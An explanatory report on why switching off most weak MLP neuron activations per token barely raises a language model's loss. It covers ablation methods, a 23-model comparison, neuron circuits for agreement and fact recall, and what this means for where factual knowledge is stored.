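# Why removing most MLP neurons in a language model barely changes its predictions, and what that says about where factual knowledge lives

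## What is an MLP neuron, and what does it mean to remove one?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, often several dozen. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. The MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer or FFN, consists of thousands of units called neurons. Researchers have argued for years about what single neurons do, and in particular whether they store facts, such as the name of the capital of France.

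In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons they studied, choosing them afresh at each token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. If neurons store facts, it seems odd that so many can be switched off with so little effect. How odd this is depends on what "switch off", "loss" and "fact" mean.

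### One token's path through a block

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no computing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A good model gives most of the probability to "Paris".

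Information about "France" can reach the position of "is" only through attention. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four learned matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads. The model multiplies the stream at "is" by the query matrix, and the stream at every position up to that point by the key matrix. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and passes the results through a softmax to get the attention pattern, a set of scores that add up to one.

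The value and output matrices determine what the head writes. The value matrix compresses the stream at each position into a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head averages these vectors in the proportions given by the attention pattern, and the output matrix expands the average to full width and adds it to the stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues stress that this half of the head is separable from the half that computes the attention pattern. If you record the pattern on one run and hold it fixed, the rest of the head is a linear map. The attention pattern changes with every prompt, but the four matrices, called the attention weights, stay fixed after training. In principle, the value and output matrices could do more than copy information, such as turning something that means "France" into something closer to "Paris".

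The MLP layer comes next. Its input is the stream at its own position, whatever attention has by then brought there.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Call the incoming stream x. (Models rescale it first, a step that does not matter here.) A layer with n neurons adds this to the stream:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, a single number that depends on x. Each wᵢ is that neuron's output vector, which is learned in training and is the same for every input. So a neuron can only move the stream along one line, and x determines how far and in which of the two directions.

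Models differ in how they compute the activation. In the older form, each neuron has one input vector kᵢ, and aᵢ = GELU(x · kᵢ). GELU(z) equals z times Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. ReLU, which is even older, sets every negative number to exactly zero.

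Here is a layer with three neurons and a stream of width two, at a token where x = (1, 2):

| Neuron | Input vector | x · k | Activation | Output vector | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.954 | (1, 1) | (1.954, 1.954) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.159 | (0, 2) | (0, −0.317) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −0.004 | (2, 0) | (−0.008, 0) |

The layer adds (1.946, 1.637) to the stream, which becomes (2.946, 3.637). If we switch off neurons 2 and 3, the stream becomes (2.954, 3.954) instead. Removing these two of the three neurons changes the layer's output by only about an eighth of its length. The stream changes by a smaller fraction of its length because it also holds what was there before the layer.

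Most recent models use a gated form called SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced. Each neuron now has two input vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and an "up" vector uᵢ, and its activation is a product:

aᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

Swish(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve much like GELU. Suppose the input vectors in the table serve as gate vectors, and the up vector of neuron 1 gives a dot product of −1.5. Its gate value is Swish(2) = 1.76, so its activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64. Neuron 1 is still by far the strongest of the three, but it now adds a vector pointing opposite to its output vector. Experimenters who rank SwiGLU neurons by strength therefore have to use the absolute value of the activation.

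*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the prediction towards "John", both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it pushes towards "John" by adding a negative multiple of its output vector.

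Shazeer justified gating empirically. On a task of filling in missing text, models of equal size reached a loss of 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.679 with GELU. Shazeer attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but that the theoretical reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

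### How much of a model is MLP

In a standard transformer, the MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, as Elhage and colleagues note. If the stream has width d, the attention heads in one block together use four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. An MLP layer typically has 4d neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector of length d, for a total of 8d² parameters. These counts leave out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which make up a larger share of small models. *Deja Vu* (2023) gives the same two-to-one ratio for OPT-175B. A SwiGLU neuron has three vectors, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the test model, to keep the parameter count the same.

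The description so far applies to a dense model, which runs its whole MLP layer on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the layer into many small MLP layers, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A copy of its model card, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, lists 40 layers, a stream of width 2,048, and 256 experts per layer with 512 neurons each. The router picks eight experts for each token, and one additional shared expert runs on every token.

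Those figures put the MLP share of parameters far above two-thirds. An expert has 3 × 2,048 × 512 parameters, about 3.1 million, so the 257 experts in each of 40 layers hold about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion. Each layer has about 131,600 neurons, but the router leaves out more than 96 percent of them at any one token, so only 4,608 run even before the experiment removes any. Tigges and colleagues kept the 512 in the shared expert and removed neurons only from the other 4,096, so the 92.2 percent is a percentage of those 4,096.

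### Loss, and what a rise of 2.9 percent amounts to

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

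A percentage rise in loss means little without the starting value, which depends on the model and the text. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports a loss of 1.89 for Mistral 7B and 2.24 for the smaller OPT 1.3B, both measured on 100,000 tokens from a large mixed collection of text. A loss of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.89), or 15.1 percent, for the correct token. This is a geometric mean, and some individual probabilities are close to 0 while others are close to 1. A 2.9 percent rise in loss, to 1.945, lowers the typical probability to 14.3 percent and raises perplexity from 6.62 to 6.99. Starting from 2.24, the same percentage rise lowers the typical probability from 10.6 to 10.0 percent. In relative terms, the probability drops by about 5 percent for Mistral 7B and 6 percent for OPT 1.3B.

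That is a small change, but it is an average, and many different patterns of damage could produce it. The loss would also rise 2.9 percent from 1.89 if one token in every thirteen became half as likely and nothing else changed. If one token in a hundred completes a fact, the whole rise could come from those tokens alone, each becoming about 240 times less likely. This extreme case is improbable, but we can't rule it out from the loss alone, so finding out what happens to facts requires testing them directly.

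### Ways to switch a neuron off

To remove, or ablate, a neuron, researchers replace the activation the model computed with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the MLP's output. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a reference set of texts, so the neuron adds the same amount whatever the input. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on a different input, often one picked at random.

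Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If every reference text has the form "The capital of X is", mean ablation removes a neuron's contribution to *which* country is in question, but keeps whatever it contributes to the expectation that a city comes next. Zero ablation removes both. An average activation may be a value that no real input produces, whereas *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because every replacement is a set of activations that did occur.

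The usual objection to setting a component's output to zero, called zero ablation, is that zero isn't inherently neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value to the model. If a component's output is normally near 5, the later layers have been trained with values near 5, and a sudden 0 can disrupt them even if the component carried no useful information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found this problem in practice, since its pruned models had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation.

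*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the damage from removing a component into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can give later layers false information or put them in a state that never came up in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least. Every constant deletes the same information, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing.

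Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component (a whole attention head or MLP layer, not a single neuron), the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. On these figures, most of the importance measured by zero ablation of such components is an artefact of using zero. The method also affects which components look important. They compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking they got by swapping in activations from the same prompt with other names. The rank correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, but only 0.59 for zero ablation.

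Setting a unit to zero is not always more damaging than setting it to its mean. The damage depends on how far the replacement lies from the values the unit normally takes. When Pochinkov and colleagues switched off a random half of the units inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.49 with zeros and to 2.43 with means. The results are close because most of those units have activations centred near zero, so their means are nearly zero too. Replacing the activations with ones resampled from random or machine-generated text raised the loss to between 4.5 and 5.9. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeros significantly less damaging than means.

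By that standard, Tigges and colleagues intervene gently. They set to zero only the neurons that were weakest at that token, so each activation changes only a little. Spoofing is therefore less of a worry than in studies that zero whole layers, though thousands of small changes can still add up.

### Switching off at one token and deleting for good

If the next token gives the three-neuron layer the input x = (2, −1), the products with the input vectors become −1, 3 and −1. Neuron 2, which hardly mattered at the first token, now has an activation of 3.0 and supplies almost the whole output. An experimenter who chooses which neurons to keep at each token will keep neuron 2 and drop the other two, and the output will again barely change. Permanently deleting neurons 2 and 3 after the first token would have removed almost all of the layer's output at the second.

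The first procedure is per-token ablation and the second is permanent pruning. Reports that a model "needs only 8 percent of its neurons" nearly always rest on the first, but readers often take them to mean the second. Engineers who want faster models add to the confusion by calling both "pruning". *ShadowLLM* (2024) distinguishes static sparsity, which permanently removes a neuron, from contextual sparsity, which depends on the input. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) uses the term "dynamic neuron pruning" for dropping a neuron for a single pass when it falls below a threshold.

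As *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes it, the rule for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, in every layer and at every token, and sets the rest to zero. The selection is made afresh at each token, so the 320 neurons kept can change. The model has to compute all 4,096 activations before the weak ones can be identified. *Deja Vu* handled this by running each input twice, first to record which neurons produce large outputs and then using only those neurons.

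A layer that keeps only a few neurons at each token can still use most of them over a short passage. If a dense layer kept a random 7.8 percent of its neurons at each token, more than 98 percent would be kept at least once within 50 tokens, or roughly two sentences of prose. Real choices are far from random, and some neurons are kept much more often than others. Still, *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* reports that even when only about 10 percent of units are dropped at each token, it becomes hard to find any that stay active throughout a long sequence.

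Per-token ablation also differs from what Li and Janson call total ablation, in which the replacement value carries no information about the input. In per-token ablation, the input determines which neurons are set to zero, and every neuron keeps its strong activations. The experiment therefore measures how much a neuron's weak activations contribute to the model's predictions, not the effect of removing the neuron entirely.

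### What counts as a fact

In this report, a fact is a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris, where the model can supply the object without finding it in the prompt. If the prompt already says that Paris is the capital of France, the model can answer correctly by copying, so a correct answer isn't evidence that it has learned the fact.

A model stores a fact in its weights, where it remains even when no prompt is running. It recalls the fact when activations pass from layer to layer on a given prompt and give "Paris" a high probability. Recall can fail while the fact is still stored. If we block the attention heads that carry information from "France" to "is" in "The capital of France is", the model will probably fail to answer "Paris" although every weight is intact. One popular account nonetheless ties storage and recall closely together. As *DART-ing Through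 the Drift* (2026) summarises it, this account treats MLP layers as repositories of factual knowledge whose neurons are entries that the context activates. The difference between storage and recall also matters for safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

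Per-token ablation changes activations but not weights, so it cannot erase a stored fact. If the model still answers "Paris" with 90% of the eligible neurons set to zero, recall on that prompt did not depend on their weak activations. The same neurons may fire strongly and be essential for a question about Peru.

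## How many neurons does a model need on each token?

The neurons of a modern language model almost never have an activation of exactly zero. On any one token, a few have large activations and most have small ones. Researchers who want to explain a prediction need to know whether they can ignore the small ones. If predictions depended on the combined effect of thousands of small activations, knowing what makes each neuron fire strongly would explain little of what the model does. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether the small activations matter by removing them.

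### The Goodfire experiment

In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experimenters ranked all 4,096 neurons from the eight chosen experts together by activation strength and kept the top 320. Each expert therefore kept 40 of its 512 neurons on average, but one might keep 100 and another only five.

This rule is crude. It ignores the length of the output vectors, so a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 ranks above one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 3, although the second adds three times as much to the residual stream. It also keeps the same number of neurons in every layer. A better rule could probably keep fewer neurons for the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, so 320 is an upper limit on how many the model needs to stay within that rise.

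Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are strongly positive (above the 97th percentile) or strongly negative (below the 3rd), which together make up 6 percent of cases. This is close to the figure from the ablation, where keeping 7.8 percent of the neurons at each token means that the average neuron is kept on 7.8 percent of the tokens its expert processes. The strong activations are also the ones people can describe. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could simulate its strong activations well enough to undo 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

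The paper describes the effects on the model's capabilities as modest, though reasoning held up less well. The experimenters restored it by putting back activations they call "double-negative". The name most likely refers to the signs of the gate value and the up value, which are multiplied to give a SwiGLU neuron's activation. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that each factor can be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes do quite different things. When both factors are negative, the activation is positive but usually small, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. For example, a double-negative activation with an up value of −3 is at most 0.84, whereas an up value of +3 and a gate input of 2 give 5.3. Keeping only the strongest activations will therefore remove most double-negative ones, whatever they contribute.

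A small rise in average loss can hide damage to reasoning as well as factual recall. If ablation caused one wrong step per thousand tokens, the average loss would barely change, but a 3,000-token solution would contain about three wrong steps. So the 2.9 percent figure is good evidence about ordinary next-token prediction but much weaker evidence about tasks that take many steps.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

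The Goodfire figure excludes the 512 neurons of the shared expert, which all stayed on. When inneratom-ai included them in a follow-up study, the total kept came to 320 + 512 = 832 of the model's 4,608 active neurons per layer, or about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all 4,608 together, so that weak neurons in the shared expert could also be removed, keeping 12 percent of them was enough to stay within the same 2.9 percent.

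| What counts | Kept per layer | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts only | 320 | 4,096 | 7.8% |
| Chosen experts plus the untouched shared expert | 832 | 4,608 | 18% |
| All active neurons, ranked together | about 553 | 4,608 | 12% |
| The same 553, with the experts the router left out | about 553 | 131,584 | 0.4% |

All four rows describe the same model at about the same loss. The 12 percent figure is the best one to compare with a dense model, because it covers every neuron that runs and exempts none from the ranking. The Goodfire team exempted the shared expert from the ranking and then left it out of the count, which matters more than the expert's size suggests. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) reports that a neuron in a shared expert affects accuracy more, on average, than a neuron in an expert that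 the router selects.

Still, nobody seriously disputes the basic result for mixture-of-experts models. A year before the Goodfire study, *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that ordinary models of this kind keep most of their ability without extra training when they use only the neurons with large activations.

### The same test on 23 models

Seeing how the need for neurons changes with size or design requires testing more than one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured the share of neurons each model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit, whereas the Goodfire team had fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss.

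In all four dense families the share falls as models grow. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, it falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons rises, because the larger model has so many more to begin with:

- Gemma 3 270M has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, which makes 36,864. Of these it needs 37.9 percent, or about 14,000.
- Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, which makes 1,333,248. Of these it needs 21.5 percent, or about 286,000.

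The larger model has 36 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and the share it needs on each token is lower by a factor of only 1.76, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons. Part of the increase comes from having 3.4 times as many layers. The rest comes from needing more neurons in each layer, about 4,600 compared with about 780. If the 27B model needed only 14,000 neurons per token, as the smaller model does, it would be using about 1 percent of its neurons.

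The other families show the same direction at different speeds. The last column below is a rough calculation from the models' advertised sizes.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 35% |
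| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 18% |

The Gemma figure looks dramatic partly because the Gemma models span a hundredfold range of sizes, compared with fourfold for Granite. But the families still differ a lot per doubling in size. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2B Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7B OLMo model.

The study's budget probably exaggerates the rise somewhat. It lets loss increase by 2.9 percent, and larger models usually start from a lower loss, so the budget allows them a smaller absolute increase. At the starting losses given earlier, it would allow an increase of 0.065 for OPT 1.3B (from 2.24) and 0.055 for Mistral 7B (from 1.89). The larger model has to keep more neurons to stay within this stricter limit. The stricter limit is unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference, but it may account for some of the milder rises,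 such as Granite's.

The number of neurons needed also rises between two mixture-of-experts models, Granite 1B-A400M and 3B-A800M, though mostly because the larger one has more layers. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs only 12 percent of its 184,320 active neurons, or about 22,000, which is fewer than the 31,000 needed by the dense Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The router has already discarded most of the neurons before the ranking starts, and it evidently selects them well. A large model can therefore predict each token with few neurons if its designers build in the selection, but the dense models in this study did not learn to use so few on their own.

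The finding about shares has good independent support. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 with a different rule and a different measure of damage. The rule, top-p, keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the layer's total. In the three-neuron example of the previous section, the activations are 1.954, −0.159 and −0.004. Neuron 1 accounts for 92 percent of the total, so with p = 0.9 the rule would keep only that neuron. It would keep more neurons on a token where the activations were more even.

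Szatkowski and colleagues then raised the share of zeros until average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion benchmarks fell to 99 percent of its original value. This share, which they call critical sparsity, tended to rise with model size. Accuracy held up best when the zeros were in the neurons' activations, rather than in the MLP layer's input or the gate values alone. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* extends the trend to mixture-of-experts models with up to 397 billion parameters. So larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, whether one measures loss or accuracy. The evidence that they need a larger *number* of neurons comes mainly from the 23-model study.

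### Is a model with 286,000 active neurons "clean"?

The two Goodfire publications and the reply to them are part of an argument about how hard language models are to understand. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are still unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata also rejects superposition as an explanation of why neurons looked so confusing in the past.

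Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many of the weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The sparsity result is important to the argument because, if the weak responses make no difference to the model's predictions, an interpreter can call this the Titanic neuron and ignore them.

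The two pieces of evidence aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3-32B is dense, whereas Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model. In a dense model that needs 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on more than a fifth of all tokens. The Titanic neuron would probably be needed on text about steam engines as well as the Titanic. Cammarata could reply that weak activations mostly add related meanings and seldom arbitrary ones. That may be right, but the 23-model study doesn't test it. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90 percent claim.

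The number of neurons a model needs on each token affects how much work it takes to explain a prediction completely. In Gemma 3 27B, a researcher would have to account for about 286,000 activations at a single position, even if each were easy to describe. An engineer who wants to make a model cheaper to run cares instead about the share of neurons needed, which falls as models get larger.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be less selective than they appear. inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations. Neurons in experts seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. If a router sends mostly place names to one expert, every neuron there will have its strongest activations on place names, because it receives little else. To test whether this explained the result, inneratom-ai grouped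 the same tokens with k-means, which clusters similar vectors. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's.

In those two models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens and would also appear if they were sorted in another sensible way. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be different, because its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but inneratom-ai has not run the check on it. The finding is about selectivity, so it does not affect the 12 percent figure.

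In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection by asking which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rest on. The post proposes harder material: random gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to get round safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt. It argues that people want interpretability for situations nobody has anticipated, so success on familiar text proves little. There is some evidence that the choice of text affects sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varied substantially between tasks, and that models generally tolerated more zeros on tasks they were already good at, so unfamiliar text may well need more neurons than the averages suggest.

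### A circuit of a hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336) are enough to control subject-verb agreement. By comparison, the 8B Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons on each token.

The task is to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In some prompts, a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers took 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the model's choice of verb to that activation. They then kept the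 highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

Such a set of neurons is a circuit, and the test of it is its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 2.75 for the circuit and 0.5 for the fully ablated model, then faithfulness is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should do no better than with all its neurons ablated. A circuit of about 200 neurons got nearly perfect results on both tests.

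Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute much of that conclusion to researchers measuring the output of the MLP layer, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Circuits built from these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations.

Faithfulness measures only the difference between two words' scores, so a model may need more than 200 neurons to predict a token even if 200 are enough to preserve that difference. Suppose the full model gives "are" a score of 8 and "is" a score of 5. If ablation lowered these to 2 and −1, the difference would still be 3 and faithfulness would be perfect, but "are" might now rank below hundreds of other words, which would make the loss much higher.

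Mean ablation also greatly reduces the number of neurons the circuit needs. It preserves whatever the neurons contribute equally to all the prompts, here the expectation that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to include the neurons that distinguish singular from plural. The Goodfire experiment instead sets the removed neurons to zero, and the model has to predict all the words in ordinary text, which require different mixtures of grammar, facts and style.

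The two studies also count neurons differently. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position, so one that matters at both "athlete" and "managers" counts twice. The 23-model study counts neurons at a single position. Also, a circuit is chosen for a particular task, whereas per-token ablation starts again at each token and isn't tied to a task.

Circuits can also explain how a model recalls facts. Arora and colleagues asked the chat-tuned version of the same model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50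 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These neurons clearly affect the answer. But the 257 are the ones above a chosen threshold, and a lower threshold would give a longer list. The experiment also didn't show that the model could answer with the rest of its neurons switched off.

### Why a sparse model isn't a small one

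Engineers noticed long before this debate that most neurons do little on any given input. In ReLU models, many activations are exactly zero, and skipping those neurons doesn't change the output. Szatkowski and colleagues cite findings from 2021 and 2023 that many transformer activations become zero during ordinary training, even though the training isn't designed to produce zeros. *Deja Vu* used this to run models faster. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as predicting which attention heads and parts of the MLP layer will be active for each input, so that the model can skip the others without retraining.

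Since the switch to SwiGLU, few neurons can be skipped without error, because SwiGLU activations are small but almost never zero. Some engineers have replaced SwiGLU with ReLU in existing models, which often takes extra training and can make the model worse. Others drop the smallest activations and accept some error, as the Goodfire team did.

A few recent models use squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7 percent of the MLP activations in Nemotron-H-8B are exactly zero, and that this share hardly varies between batches of text. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros started at about 50 percent and rose rapidly during training to 82 percent. The similarity between the 92.7 percent and Goodfire's 92.2 percent is a coincidence. Skipping the zeros in Nemotron-H-8B doesn't change the loss,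 whereas removing the weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raises it.

Skipping neurons with weak activations saves less computation than these percentages suggest. The model must compute every neuron's gate and up values before it can tell which activations are weak, and this takes two-thirds of the computation in a SwiGLU layer. Skipping 92.2 percent of the remaining third saves about 31 percent of the layer's computation. To save more, the model needs a separately trained predictor to identify the neurons with strong activations in advance, and the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

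The model doesn't get any smaller either, because the next token may need neurons that this one didn't. Sedghi and colleagues, for example, trained models in which binary trees of neurons replace each MLP layer, and every token follows one path from the root to the end of a branch. In a tree with eight levels, a token uses eight of the 255 neurons, or about 3 percent. Yet many tokens together reached 80 percent of the branch ends, and 99 percent in trees with four levels.

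Designing a model this way from the start makes its predictions slightly worse. With trees of seven levels, where each token uses 7 of 127 neurons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 17.57, against 15.83 for a dense model that Sedghi and colleagues trained on the same amount of text. The tree model's loss was about 3.8 percent higher.

Neuron use is very uneven, however. In these trees, a single path received more than half of the traffic. Use is also uneven inside ordinary experts. When *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* kept only the strongest 5 percent of activations in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the average neuron in one first-layer expert was kept 235 times over a sample of Wikipedia text, while a handful were kept more than 2,000 times. The paper takes this as a sign that some of the other neurons could be removed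 permanently. The counts alone don't establish that, since a neuron that fires strongly once in ten thousand tokens may be the one that matters for a rare name.

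## Why does the prediction survive?

Removing neurons may barely change the prediction because they contributed little, or because the rest of the network can produce nearly the same prediction without them. How much each explanation matters depends on what the experimenter removes. Per-token ablation removes only weak activations. Removing a whole MLP layer also removes the strong ones, and deleting a fixed set of neurons removes their activations on every later token, weak or strong.

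### A few activations supply most of the output

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the strongest neuron activations explain most of what Gemma 3 4B computes. The activations on any one token are heavy-tailed, meaning most are weak and a few are far stronger.

Part of the cause may be that a SwiGLU activation is the product of a gate value and an up value, so moderate variation in those values produces much larger variation in the activation. If both values are three times their usual size, the activation is nine times its usual size, and if both are a third of their usual size, it is a ninth.

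The Goodfire team's finding that neurons have most of their effect in the outermost 6 percent of their activations is consistent with this explanation. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) provides some evidence from the opposite experiment, reporting that suppressing the large positive gate values made trained models worse. Those models had only 9 million and 30 million parameters, so the result is only suggestive for a model a thousand times larger.

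Heavy tails help explain why per-token ablation has little effect, because the rule for choosing neurons keeps the tail. They don't explain why removing a fixed set of neurons could also have little effect, since a neuron that is weak at one token may be in its tail at the next. Neurons that never fire are the exception. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text, so removing them would change nothing on similar text.

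Heavy tails also cannot fully explain the result of per-token ablation. The dense Gemma 3 models that inneratom-ai tested need between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons on each token. Many of those neurons must have moderate activations, which matter together even if few of them matter individually.

### Weak contributions partly cancel

Thousands of small contributions could still add up to a large one. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1, the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.05, and every output vector has length 1. The weak neurons then have 37 percent of the total activation strength. How much of the layer's output they supply depends on where their output vectors point:

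|Σ aᵢwᵢ|² = Σ aᵢ² + Σ aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

If the directions are random, the dot products are positive about as often as negative, so the last sum is roughly zero. The strong group then has a length of √320, or 17.9, and the weak group has a length of 0.05 × √3,776, or 3.1. If the directions within each group were all the same, the lengths would be 320 and 189.

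| Directions within each group | Strong group | Weak group | Weak as a share of strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Average cosine of 0.01 between pairs | 36.6 | 19.1 | 52% |
| All the same | 320 | 189 | 59% |

In the random case, switching off the weak neurons removes only about 3 percent of the output's squared length and changes its direction by about 10 degrees.

Training sets the real output vectors, so they are not random, and the middle row of the table shows that even slight alignment spoils the calculation. In a stream of width 2,048, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so an average cosine of 0.01 would be undetectable in any single pair. But the weak group contains seven million pairs, and this slight alignment across them makes the group's sum six times as long as it would be with random directions.

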